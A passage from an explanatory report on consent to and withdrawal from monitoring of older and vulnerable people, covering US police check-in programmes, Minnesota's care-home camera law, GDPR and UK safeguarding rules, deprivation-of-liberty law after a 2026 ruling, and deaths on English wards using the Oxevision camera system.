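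The equivalent American agencies are the states' adult protective services. Their rules vary, but they generally investigate reports of abuse, neglect and self-neglect, and an adult with capacity can refuse their help. If the investigator thinks the adult can't make that decision, the agency can ask a court to appoint a guardian or order protective services. Cancelling check-ins will seldom amount to self-neglect. But if the monitored person has also stopped eating and her flat is full of rotting food, the cancellation is one more reason for somebody to go and talk to her.

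These powers are slow and depend on someone meeting her, so they are a poor response to a possible fall this afternoon. But they work much better than calling the police when the worry is that she has been getting more confused for months.

### Daily calls from the sheriff

Some American police forces check every day on older people who have agreed to it. Route Fifty's *With a Daily Dial, Police Reach Out to Seniors* (2017) describes the usual arrangement. A computer calls at a time the person has chosen, and she presses a number if she is OK. If she doesn't answer, it calls again. The police then usually try her emergency contact before they send an officer.

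WHYY's *'I'll be with you for the rest of my life'* reports that the programme in New Castle County, Delaware, has about 200 members, most of whom get a call every day. An officer goes to someone's home eight to ten times a month, or roughly once per member every two years. Most of the people visited are fine and just didn't pick up, but several rescues have followed unanswered calls. One man of 74 had been trapped for 19 hours in a garage hotter than 90°F (32°C). His case also shows that a daily morning call won't reveal an afternoon fall until the next day.

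Check-in programmes differ in what they count as an answer. In Arizona, the Yuma County Sheriff's Office's automated *Are You Ok?* programme treats any answered call as confirmation that the subscriber is well, so she can listen to the message and hang up. In Southampton, Massachusetts, members ring the police between 7 am and noon, and the police ring anyone who hasn't called, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Southampton police unveils new reassurance program* (2022). This would suit someone who hates being asked, provided she remembers to call.

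The Maryland Department of Aging runs its statewide *Senior Call Check and Notification Program* through a contractor. The program requires someone to press a button, and makes up to three automated calls before trying the person's chosen contact. But it counts leaving that contact a voicemail as reaching them, so a woman could be on the floor while the only warning is an unheard message on her son's phone. The terms also warn that police might not do a welfare check promptly, or at all.

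Many programmes set the terms of entry when people enrol. The enrolment form for the Village of Scarsdale, New York, has residents authorise the police to get in "by any means necessary" in an emergency. The forms for three other local programmes are Catawba County, North Carolina's *"Are You Okay?" Program Application Form Instructions*; the City of Hometown, Illinois's *RUOK Registration Packet* (2023); and the Co-op City Department of Public Safety's *Are You Okay Program* (2026), for a housing development in the Bronx. The table compares some of the terms.

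| Programme | Entry | Pausing or leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Yuma County Sheriff's Office | Subscriber must accept forced entry if necessary and have two keyholders nearby | Subscriber must notify dispatchers in advance |
| Catawba County | Resident signs one of two statements, allowing entry or refusing it | By phone or email |
| City of Hometown | Giving details of a key is voluntary | At any time, for any reason, but the participant agrees to notify the police |
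| Co-op City Department of Public Safety | Staff may drill out the locks at the resident's expense if the keyholder is unavailable | Staff remove residents who repeatedly cause non-emergency alarms |
| Maryland Department of Aging | Terms don't authorise entry | At any time, but processing may take up to seven days |

Catawba County's form is the best model for a home assistant. It lets a resident accept the calls, and a visit from a deputy if she and her contacts don't answer, without consenting to forced entry. The police could probably still enter if they saw her unconscious through the window, because the emergency-aid rule doesn't depend on her consent. But refusing consent on the form prevents them from treating an unanswered phone as permission. Maryland's rule that people must apply for themselves is also worth copying, since it keeps a daughter from enrolling her mother without asking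 her.

American courts generally allow people to withdraw consent to a search. If a subscriber who signed a form permitting entry shouts through the door that she is well and wants the deputy to go away, the form should no longer justify going in. He would need a reasonable basis for believing that there was an emergency despite what she said.

The cancellation terms create a risk for people who quit by not answering, because an unanswered call brings an officer. In Maryland, a woman who has properly cancelled could in principle still get calls for a week, and the police could be notified if she ignored them. When an automated caller accepts a spoken "don't ring me again", it should also cancel any permission to enter the home that the person gave when joining.

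## Withdrawing consent to monitoring at home and in care homes

In Minnesota, a nursing-home resident can refuse a camera in her room even if she doesn't understand what it is for. Section 144.6502 of the Minnesota Statutes, *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, normally requires her own written consent. A representative may consent for her only if a medical professional has determined that she currently can't understand and appreciate the nature and consequences of the monitoring, and only if she hasn't objected. She can object in speech, by a visible sign or with a communication aid.

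Somebody must ask the resident before her representative signs the form. The representative has to explain what the device is, what limits the resident can put on it and who may see the recordings, and tell her that she can refuse all recording. The form records the date, who was present and an acknowledgement that she did not object. The law recognises three kinds of representative, in this order: a court-appointed guardian, a health care agent and someone the resident has named in writing. A daughter therefore can't consent for the resident just because she visits every day or pays the fees.

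The veto protects a resident only if somebody really asks her, and the representative's power depends on a medical finding that the representative might exaggerate. A 2025 state senate bill, which Heikel (2025) summarises in *S.F. No. 1918*, proposed requiring the representative to attest that the resident's medical professional had made the finding. The 2025 edition of the statute does not include this requirement.

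Residents may withdraw consent at any time, and the facility must then make the original form available for updating. The statute does not make clear whether a resident can end monitoring that her guardian consented to. Suppose a resident with dementia shrugs when asked about a camera in January, her guardian consents, and in March she points at the camera and says, "Take it away." The statute gives the right to withdraw to the resident, or to the representative "if the representative is consenting on behalf of the resident". On a narrow reading, only the guardian could end the monitoring. The better reading is that her words are enough, because the guardian could not have consented if she had said them in January.

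A facility may not refuse to admit a resident, or remove her, because it disagrees with her decision about monitoring. Any contract term that says otherwise is void. A care home there could not give Louis the choice some of the focus groups had in mind, to accept alerts or lose his support, at least if the alerts came from a camera.

Illinois has a similar law, the Authorized Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities Act. It also stops anyone from consenting over a resident's objection, but it lets more relatives consent if she hasn't objected and a physician finds that she can't understand the monitoring. A spouse can then consent, and so can an adult child with the written agreement of the resident's other adult children. This is more practical for families who never arranged a health care agent, but it also gives the decision to relatives who may like monitoring more than she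 does.

These laws don't apply to someone monitored in her own house. Minnesota's statute covers nursing homes, boarding care homes and assisted living facilities, and relies on the facility to keep the form and, in some cases, take down the camera. A private home has nobody to do this. The statute also covers only devices that capture sound or pictures, so it wouldn't cover a radar unit or door sensor even in a nursing home. At home, an American who wants monitoring to stop has to rely on the provider's contract, general privacy law and state rules about recording conversations.

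### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that monitor people at home as well as to institutions. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Neither version covers someone who handles personal data for purely personal or household purposes, so a daughter who runs a camera for herself may be exempt, but the company that stores the pictures for her is not.

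A company needs a lawful ground under Article 6 to process any personal data. For health data it must also meet a condition in Article 9. A record that a man got out of bed four times in the night becomes health data once the company uses it to judge how ill he is.

Consent can satisfy both articles, though for health data it has to be explicit. Under Article 7, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. If the woman in the kitchen agreed by saying "yes" to the assistant, she should be able to withdraw by saying "stop". A provider that makes her find a web form or ring an office in working hours doesn't meet that standard. The provider's use of her data before she withdrew remains lawful, but she can ask it to delete the data unless it has another legal reason to keep them. If the woman has capacity and her daughter ticked the consent box for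 her, the woman has not consented.

Providers sometimes rely on legal grounds other than consent. A company may process some data because it needs it to perform a contract, or because it has a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh. For health data, a care service whose staff owe a duty of confidentiality can often rely on a legal condition that allows processing to provide health or social care. When a provider relies on these grounds, a person who tells it to stop has no consent to withdraw, but she can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and she can cancel the service.

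The provider should choose its legal ground for monitoring someone before it starts. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejects switching to another ground when there is a problem with consent. If switching were allowed, a provider could ask for permission and carry on monitoring after the person withdrew it.

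In an emergency, a provider can rely on Article 6, which allows processing that is necessary to protect the person's vital interests, in practice their life. For health data, Article 9 also requires that the person be physically or legally incapable of giving consent. This covers someone who is unconscious but not someone who is awake, has capacity and refuses, however dangerous the refusal may be.

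### The UK's safeguarding ground

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a list of "recognised legitimate interests" to the UK version of the GDPR, one of which is safeguarding a vulnerable individual. The list took effect on 5 February 2026, along with the Act's main data-protection changes (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the older legitimate-interests ground, a provider has to balance its reasons against the person's rights. The new ground doesn't require that balancing, but the processing must still be necessary for safeguarding (Clyde & Co, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, 2025).

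An adult counts as vulnerable if the provider has reasonable cause to suspect all of the following:

- she has needs for care and support
- she is experiencing, or at risk of, neglect or physical, mental or emotional harm
- because of those needs, she can't protect herself against the neglect, harm or risk

The definition of an adult at risk doesn't mention capacity. A woman who thinks clearly but can't get up from the floor could qualify, because her physical needs may leave her unable to protect herself, but someone who can manage her own risks and just prefers not to answer questions shouldn't qualify. The Act also allows protection "relating to a type of individual", but each adult must still be at risk under the definition, so this doesn't permit a provider to monitor every frail customer over 85.

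The new ground satisfies only Article 6. To share health data, the provider also needs an Article 9 condition, and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate one for safeguarding. It covers processing without consent where the person can't give consent, where the provider can't reasonably be expected to obtain it, or where asking would undermine the protection. The processing must also be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A clear "no" from someone with capacity doesn't fit any of those three situations comfortably, because the provider was able to ask and got an answer. A person can also object to processing under the new ground, and the provider must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

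The 2025 Act's list also includes "responding to an emergency", but this doesn't cover one man's fall in his bedroom. The Act takes its definition of an emergency from Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which deals with events that threaten serious damage across the country or a region, such as a major flood.

### A bedroom sensor and an unanswered call

Suppose an 80-year-old man in England lives alone and has capacity. He has consented to motion sensors in his bedroom and hall, and to a call at nine each morning. He has agreed that the provider may ring his sister, who has a key, if he misses two calls. The table applies the law to a night when he turns off the bedroom sensor.

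| Time | What happens | What the provider may process | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 pm | He turns off the bedroom sensor | A note that he turned it off, and nothing further from the bedroom | Nobody, unless he agreed to that |
| Tuesday, 9 am | He doesn't answer | The missed call and the hall sensor's data | Nobody yet |
| 9.15 am | He misses a second call | The same | His sister, who learns that he hasn't answered |
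| 9.45 am | She finds him unconscious | Whatever his treatment requires, including health details | The ambulance service |
| 10.30 am | He is awake, makes sense and says not to tell his son | What he now agrees to, and records the law requires | Not his son |

Turning off one sensor doesn't withdraw his consent to the hall sensor or the calls, so those continue. His silence on Tuesday doesn't cancel what he did on Monday, so the provider shouldn't turn the bedroom sensor back on remotely at 9.15. His sister can find out more by opening the door than she would from the sensor.

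The case becomes harder if he has also told the provider never to ring his sister. At 9.15 the provider knows only that he has missed two calls. It can use his health data on the vital-interests ground only if he is incapable of consenting, but the sensor that might have shown this is off. The GDPR doesn't specify how sure the provider must be that he is incapable. Two missed calls are weak evidence, as the example of the shut door showed. The evidence is stronger if a hall sensor has also registered nothing since Monday evening.

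The provider can reduce the problem by disclosing less. Asking its own responder to knock at an address where nobody is answering the phone reveals far less than sending a neighbour the man's diagnosis and a chart of his activity at night. The smaller disclosure is easier to justify on weak evidence and would protect him about as well.

Suppose the hall sensor detects a fall and the man answers the phone from the floor. He explains what happened, understands that he may lie there for hours and forbids the provider to tell anyone. The vital-interests ground won't justify sharing his health data, because he is able to consent and has refused. The new safeguarding ground may well satisfy Article 6, since he can't get up, but the separate condition for health data remains a serious obstacle. On this reading, the law protects his refusal much better than the wording of the new ground suggests.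 If he later stops answering or stops making sense, the vital-interests ground becomes available and the provider should call for help.

### Monitoring someone who lacks capacity

Under English law, when a person can't make the decision herself, whoever decides in her best interests must consider her objection and the distress behind it. Neither necessarily determines the outcome, so she has no veto like Minnesota's.

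A lasting power of attorney for health and welfare lets an attorney make decisions about a person's care, but only once the person lacks the capacity to make them. An attorney who handles only money can pay for a sensor but has no authority to decide that the person must accept it. If relatives and carers can't agree, they can take the dispute to the Court of Protection, which decides such matters for people who lack capacity.

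The search for a less restrictive option should begin with the harm the family fears. If a woman with dementia has fallen twice on her way to the toilet at night, a sensor that detects her leaving bed between 10 pm and 7 am may do as much good as a camera that runs all day. The alert could go to a night carer rather than four relatives. A light that comes on when she stands up might prevent a fall without sharing any information about her. If she keeps hanging a cardigan over the camera, the family has to count that as evidence against using it, even if she can't explain why.

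Minnesota's veto is simpler than England's approach and harder to evade. It suits nursing homes because staff can still find a resident on the floor if she refuses the camera. In a private house, the same rule could remove the only means of noticing a fall, and many of the people most likely to be left on the floor don't understand what they are refusing. England's approach allows for this, but it depends on a decision-maker who takes the objection seriously, which a tired daughter may not do.

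### Deprivation of liberty after June 2026

Monitoring can also help carers confine someone. If a care worker responds to a door alarm by turning a woman back each time she heads for the street, the alarm helps keep her in. The Law Society's *Identifying a deprivation of liberty in the care home setting* lists sensors and surveillance among the measures that may restrict a resident's liberty.

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving anyone of liberty without a lawful procedure, and lets anyone who is detained challenge the detention in court. In English care homes and hospitals, the procedure is an authorisation under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. Elsewhere, including at home, the procedure requires an application to a court.

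From 2014, courts followed the Supreme Court's decision in *Cheshire West*, which treated a person as confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. If she lacked capacity to agree to her living arrangements, courts assumed that she couldn't consent to the confinement either. Round-the-clock monitoring could therefore meet much of the test, even for someone who seemed happy.

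The UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West* on 2 June 2026. Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a revised code of practice under which people without capacity could consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. According to the press summary of *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices unanimously held that he could. A person can give valid consent in this way if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements and can communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about her feelings, nobody should infer that she has consented.

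When deciding whether someone is deprived of her liberty, judges must now consider the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how carers apply them, and how normal the setting is. Two points in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) matter for monitoring. If someone shows that she doesn't accept her situation, and the circumstances suggest detention, judges will usually conclude that she is deprived of her liberty. If she lives in her own home, in accordance with her wishes, restrictions have to be more severe to count, and the court's example is "a combination of restraint, medication, and seclusion".

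A sensor in the house of a contented woman with dementia is very unlikely to deprive her of her liberty. If carers lock the front door, use the sensor to keep her inside and ignore her when she bangs on the door to get out, the sensor may be part of a deprivation of liberty. Her objection doesn't automatically end the arrangement, but it can trigger the legal procedure and an independent review. What she objects to also matters, because "Stop asking me how I feel" is a complaint about questions and doesn't show that she wants to leave.

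The lower courts have started to apply the ruling, but most of their decisions depend on their own facts and don't bind other courts (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Post- AGNI case tracker*, 2026). *P's objections to early evening curfew are "compelling" evidence* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports a case in which objections to a curfew were strong evidence of a deprivation of liberty. *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a care-home resident, TW, who repeatedly objected to her placement, but mostly when talking to people from outside the home rather than to the staff she saw every day. The local authority's assessor, who had been unable to engage with TW, concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. After hearing from the social worker, the authority took a neutral position. A companion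 device that recorded only TW's daily conversations with staff might have made her seem more content than she was.

Silence can mislead assessors in the same way. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), guidance from England's Department of Health and Social Care, warns that sedation, fear of consequences, pressure or a wish not to be a burden may stop people from saying what they want. It advises assessors to look at past behaviour, speak to family and staff, and visit more than once if necessary. If an assistant asks "Are you happy here?" every morning, a cheerful "yes" each time would be far less evidence than this guidance calls for.

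The ruling may leave compliant people with less protection, because somebody who isn't deprived of her liberty doesn't get the independent review that Article 5 requires. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The justices accepted that earlier judges had wanted such reviews for vulnerable people, but did not think this justified stretching the meaning of detention.

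Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, and intrusive monitoring can engage it whether or not anyone is confined. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case about twin sisters in which Judge Burrows found no deprivation of liberty. He relied on the Mental Capacity Act and the Care Act to protect their privacy through care planning, regular reviews and independent advocates. He rejected an argument that Article 8 also required an independent body outside the state. Someone whose family buys a camera privately, though, may have no council care plan and so no regular review at which to complain.

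### What residents know about their own monitoring

Clara Berridge, a gerontologist at the University of Washington, studied consent in apartment buildings where older people lived independently on low incomes. For six years, the buildings' managers had offered residents a passive monitoring system that used sensors to follow their movements. For *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* (2016), she conducted 49 interviews with residents, relatives and staff at six buildings.

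When the system raised an alert, staff followed up with the resident but didn't mention the alert, because they worried that residents would feel spied on and become dissatisfied with the system. They also knew that many residents didn't understand how much it could detect and would be alarmed to find out. A resident who thinks a staff member has dropped in to say hello can't decide whether she objects to the sensor that prompted the visit. Her continued acceptance is therefore poor evidence of consent, even if she signed a form at the start.

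In *Active Subjects of Passive Monitoring* (2017), Berridge described residents who refused the same kind of system, gave it up, or kept it but used it in ways its designers hadn't intended. Staff and relatives mainly wanted safety and efficiency. Residents cared about safety too, but also about privacy, control and contact with other people. The system was built around routines that many residents didn't follow, and it disrupted their days when they departed from those routines. The interviews took place in only a handful of buildings, so they can't establish how common such resistance is. They do show that people who seem to accept a sensor passively may be quietly managing it.

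If relatives can't reliably predict what an older person would accept, somebody has to ask her while she can still answer. A daughter who says "Mum wouldn't follow all this" may be underestimating her mother, as the children in Berridge and Wetle's interviews did, and so may not be justified in deciding for her. Berridge and colleagues later developed *Let's Talk Tech*, a web tool for people in the early stages of dementia. It explains technologies such as location tracking, home sensors and cameras, helps the person discuss them with a care partner, and records their choices for later.

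The team tested the tool with 29 pairs, each a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a care partner, and compared their answers before and after they used it. The team reported improvements on several measures, including how well care partners knew the other person's wishes. There was no comparison group, so any structured conversation might have produced some of the improvement. The pilot also couldn't show whether care partners would follow the recorded choices years later, when the dementia had got worse and they were more frightened.

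A record of this kind would be most useful if it covered what should happen when the person changes their mind. A woman who ticks "yes" to a bedroom sensor at 74 could add that her family should remove it if it upsets her or, as in a Ulysses contract, that they should keep it despite her objections as long as she is falling at night.

### Spouses, visitors and paid carers

A sensor in a shared bedroom also monitors whoever else sleeps there. In a Minnesota facility, a roommate must consent in writing before monitoring starts and may withdraw consent later. If the roommate withdraws consent and the resident leaves the camera running, the facility must remove it. If the roommate refuses from the start, the facility must offer the resident who wants the camera another available shared room, though the resident can pay for a private one. The rule works for strangers, but if a wife in assisted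 living refuses, her husband can't have a camera in their room unless one of them moves out.

No such rule covers a couple in their own home. Under the GDPR, the husband's consent doesn't cover his wife's data, so the provider needs a separate ground for monitoring her. A radar unit may not be able to tell which of them got up at three in the morning, and if it can, the provider is recording her nights too. A pad under his side of the mattress or a detector on his wrist would avoid most of the problem. If he has capacity and could use one of these, her objection to the radar should prevail, because he can be safe without it. If he has severe dementia and removes anything put on his wrist, the couple's interests conflict. She may also make best-interests decisions for him, and someone from outside should help with this decision.

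Visitors rarely get to choose whether they are monitored. Minnesota requires a sign at every entrance visitors can use, warning that cameras and audio devices may be present, but visitors aren't asked for their consent. The resident can have the device turned off while seeing a lawyer, a spiritual adviser or an intimate partner, but the visitor can't insist on it.

American law on recording conversations gives visitors some protection in private homes. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, and about a dozen states require everyone's agreement. If a resident leaves the room and her assistant records two friends talking, nobody in that conversation has agreed. A microphone that listens only after she speaks to it would reduce this risk, as would a spoken warning when the assistant detects a new voice.

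Paid carers are in a weaker position than friends because they can't leave without risking their jobs, so their consent to a camera may mean very little. Minnesota doesn't require carers' consent, but an employee who faces discipline because of a recording has the right to see it. The statute also forbids anyone to obstruct a camera without permission from the resident or her representative, so a care worker may turn it off if the resident tells him to, but not because he dislikes it. A home assistant needs a similar rule. If the carer tells it to stop recording, it should check with the woman it monitors. If she tells it to stop while the carer is beside her, it should stop, and somebody she trusts should ask her again once the carer has gone home.

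## Oxevision: a bathroom the camera could not see and a dead man recorded as asleep

A sensor can work as designed and still leave someone without help if the people watching it mistake an unclear signal for a reassuring one. This has happened on English mental health wards that use Oxevision, a camera system for patients' bedrooms. The BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports that, according to the system's maker, half of England's NHS mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these wards, have used it. Coroners, who investigate unexpected deaths at hearings called inquests, have examined the deaths of several patients on wards with the system. These patients were in hospital, but a home monitor can mislead a family in the same ways.

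### What the camera measures and when it warns staff

The unit is a little over a metre long, contains a camera and two infrared lights, and sits where the bedroom wall meets the ceiling. Laura Cozens, the maker's head of patient safety, described it in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025). The company changed its name from Oxehealth to LIO in August 2025.

To take a reading, staff select a room on a tablet or on the screen in the nurses' office. The system shows them 15 seconds of clear video so they can confirm that a reading is suitable. It estimates the patient's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, and the breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest. It gives no figure for a pulse outside 50 to 130 beats a minute or a breathing rate outside 8 to 39 breaths a minute. A patient whose breathing has slowed dangerously under sedation could therefore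 produce the same blank result as a patient the camera can't read for some harmless reason.

A separate function tracks movement and can warn staff when a patient gets out of bed, lingers in the doorway or leaves the room, or when a second person comes in. The bathroom has no camera, so the system can detect only that the patient has gone in. If she stays there for more than three minutes, it alerts staff, who must attend.

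Oxevision was not built to alert staff when a patient's heart or breathing fails. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust acknowledges in a safety report that the system makes spot checks and gives no alerts for a high or low pulse or breathing rate. Zephan Trent, one of the trust's directors, discussed that report at the Lampard Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into deaths under Essex mental health services. If a patient stops breathing, staff find out only when they next check on him. Patients may not realise this. NSUN, a network led by people who have used mental health services, argues that those who find the system reassuring often overestimate what it can do.

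The bathroom alert, by contrast, goes off for people who are well. Trent agreed that it isn't unusual to spend more than three minutes in the bathroom. If each of 16 patients on a ward did so four times a day, staff would get 64 alerts, or about one every 22 minutes. At two minutes a check, they would spend over two hours a day on checks, mostly finding that the patient is fine. Trent said staff have to attend anyway because bathrooms are a known risk area. That is reasonable, but staff who have attended dozens of times for nothing will be tempted to clear the next alert from the screen without checking.

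### Fifty minutes after a reset

The trust was detaining Morgan-Rose Hart, an autistic 18-year-old, under the Mental Health Act on an adult ward in Harlow. She had a history of self-harm, but during her three weeks there staff had reduced her observations from constant to hourly. On the afternoon of 6 July 2022 she told staff she was going to take a shower, according to INQUEST (2023), a charity that supported her family.

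Somebody reset the bathroom alert at 15:31, but nobody made the physical check that the trust's policy required. According to the coroner's report, *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), staff tried several times that afternoon to take Hart's vital signs through the system. They couldn't because she was in the bathroom, as the amber tile for her room indicated. They found her unresponsive on the bathroom floor at 16:20. Nobody had physically checked on her for two hours and 14 minutes. She died six days later. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure and that neglect contributed.

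Nobody has admitted to resetting the alert, so the reason is unknown, but the shower is a plausible one. Once a patient has said that she is going to shower, staff expect an alert three minutes later, and it will come whether she is washing her hair or in danger. The alert therefore gives them no new reason to worry. But the shower only explains why the alert went off, and she may still be in danger.

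A shower is also a good explanation for five minutes in the bathroom, a weaker one for 20 and a very poor one for 50. By 16:00 her absence should have looked much more worrying than it had at 15:31, but whoever reset the alert had removed the prompt to reconsider. Staff should be able to postpone such an alert but not close it, so that it returns after ten minutes if the patient is still in the bathroom.

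Someone also has to go to the door. Trent said that staff may call out to the patient, and a clear answer would show that she was conscious at that moment. One check might not have been enough for Hart, because she may still have been unharmed at 15:31. If the alert had kept returning and prompted a second and third check, staff would have had more chances to find her in time.

The trust could not establish who had reset the alert. Hayes found that it had no accurate record of which staff held which security passes, and that staff borrowed each other's. Someone the trust couldn't identify had a visitor's pass that opened the nursing office. A home system should record who silenced an alert and the reason they gave, because a daughter, a paid carer and the monitored person may all be able to silence it.

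The woman with the kitchen assistant could easily give it a similar explanation by saying, "I'm having a bath, leave me alone." That instruction presumably ends when the bath does. The assistant could ask whether it may check again in an hour. If she agrees and then doesn't answer when it checks, the bath no longer explains her silence.

### The last entry for Nicholas Markham

Nicholas Markham died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service, and his inquest ended in May 2026. His family's solicitors, Ison Harrison, published an account of the inquest in which they put the family's case but also report the findings that went against it.

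Staff did not physically check on Markham for many hours on his last night. They relied on Oxevision and rarely recorded vital signs. When the system couldn't produce a reading, they should have gone to look at him, but they did not always do so. They repeatedly noted "movement" without explaining it. Their final entry described him as asleep when he had already died.

The coroner ruled that he died of natural causes, from a combination of aspiration (breathing food, fluid or stomach contents into the lungs), lack of oxygen and an undiagnosed heart condition that can kill suddenly. The coroner also concluded that earlier intervention would not have changed the outcome. On that finding, his death was not one that better monitoring might have prevented. But the record that he was asleep was still false, and staff might well have made the same entry for a man who could have been saved.

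Someone could easily make that mistake, because a person lying still in bed in the middle of the night is nearly always asleep. But on a screen, sleep can look the same as unconsciousness or death, and it would take a pulse and breathing rate to tell them apart. Without a reading, "asleep" is a guess based on the hour and the patient's posture. Once written down, it looks like an observation, and a colleague who reads a column of such entries has no reason to get up and look.

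The table sets out the ambiguous signals in the two cases, along with one that applies to any monitoring system.

| What staff have | Harmless explanation | Dangerous explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tile showing "in bathroom" | She is washing | She has collapsed or harmed herself | Calling through the door, then going in if she doesn't answer |
| No pulse or breathing figure | The camera can't get a clear reading | The rate is outside the range, or has stopped | Going to the bedside |
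| A still figure in bed | He is asleep | He is unconscious or dead | Watching him breathe |
| No alert | Nothing is wrong | Someone has muted the alert, or none exists for this problem | A scheduled visit |

A better log would let staff enter "unknown" and would show when someone last confirmed that the patient was breathing. Staff who read "last confirmed breathing at 11:40 pm" at five in the morning would see that more than five hours had passed, which they couldn't tell from "asleep". The log should also show how staff made each check, because a nurse who has watched a patient's chest rise has much better evidence than one who has glanced at a tile.

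Software can make the same mistake. Suppose a home assistant writes the daughter a summary each morning, and the bedroom sensor has recorded nothing since midnight. If the assistant reports "a quiet night", she will reasonably conclude that her mother slept well. It should tell her that it has had no reading for seven hours. A lost connection creates the same problem, as the next section describes.

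### Checks on a screen in place of visits

The Essex trust has four levels of observation. At the lowest, staff must know where a patient is but don't have to keep her in sight. At the second, they check on her at least four times an hour, at unpredictable intervals. Trent told the Lampard Inquiry that staff should not carry out observations remotely at any level, and that Oxevision only assists them.

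The jury in Hart's case found that staff had mainly used Oxevision to complete observations, except those at level three. Most ward staff told the inquest that they had no training in the system, INQUEST reports. The system may also seem adequate for the lowest level of observation. If staff only need to know where a patient is, a tile showing "in bathroom" is enough, but it doesn't show how she is. In Markham's case, according to Ison Harrison, the coroner found that some staff misunderstood the system's purpose and took too much reassurance from it.

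Elise Sebastian, 16, died in April 2021 after staff at a unit in Colchester found her unresponsive in her bedroom. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, but the BBC reports evidence at her inquest that the alert system for her room was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes. The trust told the coroner that it had since changed the alert system.

The cameras aren't entirely to blame. Three workers admitted falsifying their notes from the day staff found Hart, which people can also do without cameras. The health regulator had also criticised the trust's observation of patients in 2022. A badly run ward would miss checks with or without Oxevision, and Hayes wrote only that some staff "may have been" using it instead of seeing patients face to face.

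Even so, a screen makes a missed visit easier to excuse. A nurse who stays in the office can look at a tile, write "in bathroom" and believe she has checked, whereas without a screen she would have to knowingly invent the entry. The carers in the dementia study mentioned earlier didn't falsify anything, but they too visited less often once they had sensors.

### Whether the cameras make patients safer

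Cozens told the inquiry of 1,774 incidents in which the system had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said it had helped prevent falls on a dementia ward. This is believable, because someone with dementia who gets up at night may fall within a minute or two, and an alert when they leave the bed could bring a nurse in time. The system also lets staff take a pulse without waking the patient, and staff told Trent that trends in the readings had helped them identify sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

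But a count of successes can't show how many patients would have come to harm without the camera, since staff might have found some of them on their rounds. It also leaves out the times the system falsely reassured staff.

The inquiry gave two statisticians at the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, 45 research papers to assess. At the Lampard Inquiry (2026) in July, they explained why comparing a ward before and after a change is risky. If a ward gets cameras in the same month that it solves a staffing problem, a drop in incidents could come from either. Comparing the ward with similar wards over the same period would help, and choosing at random which wards get cameras would be better still.

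They concluded that the research gave "limited and cautious support" for systems like Oxevision. Edwards, in *Mental health services in Essex*, quotes their view that the technology is feasible but that no strong, independent evidence shows it makes patients safer. NSUN cites a 2024 review of surveillance on wards in which 28.1% of the studies declared conflicts of interest. A trust therefore can't justify filming someone who objects by pointing to a proven benefit, although none of this proves that the cameras do harm.

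### Consent on a locked ward

Cozens was asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, and replied, "Possibly, yes." She accepted that the platform might not suit everyone and thought staff needed to explain it properly to patients. The campaign group Stop Oxevision, made up of current and former patients, told the inquiry that many people had found the platform intrusive, dehumanising and traumatising.

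For some patients the camera may worsen the illness that brought them to hospital. Sophie Alderman, who died in August 2022 aged 27, feared that people were spying on her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring contributed to her paranoia, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. She said there was no clear record that her daughter had understood the camera or consented to it. A similar problem could arise at home if a person with dementia already believes that strangers are watching her, because a camera would make that belief partly true.

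The Essex trust said in October 2025 that it always used Oxevision with patients' consent. Other evidence makes this hard to accept. An audit of the consent process that year gave only "limited assurance", as Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) points out. The trust had also been rewriting its rules:

- **February 2025:** NHS England published principles for using digital technology on mental health wards.
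- **May 2025:** The trust brought in a new operating procedure, which it attributed to that guidance. It told the inquiry so late that the chair, Baroness Lampard, postponed a day's evidence and declared herself "extremely dissatisfied", according to the BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*. The inquiry's lawyer later said that the changes particularly affected consent.
- **March 2026:** After a complaint by a patient known as Miss B, the health ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate her for failings over Oxevision and to change its policy again.
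- **After the ombudsman's decision:** The trust considered pausing the system but chose to continue with extra controls. The camera is now off unless a patient gives informed consent to switching it on.

Keeping the camera off by default is an improvement because a patient who says nothing, or is too ill to understand the question, is no longer filmed. It also fits the general law on consent described in the previous section better than treating silence as agreement does.

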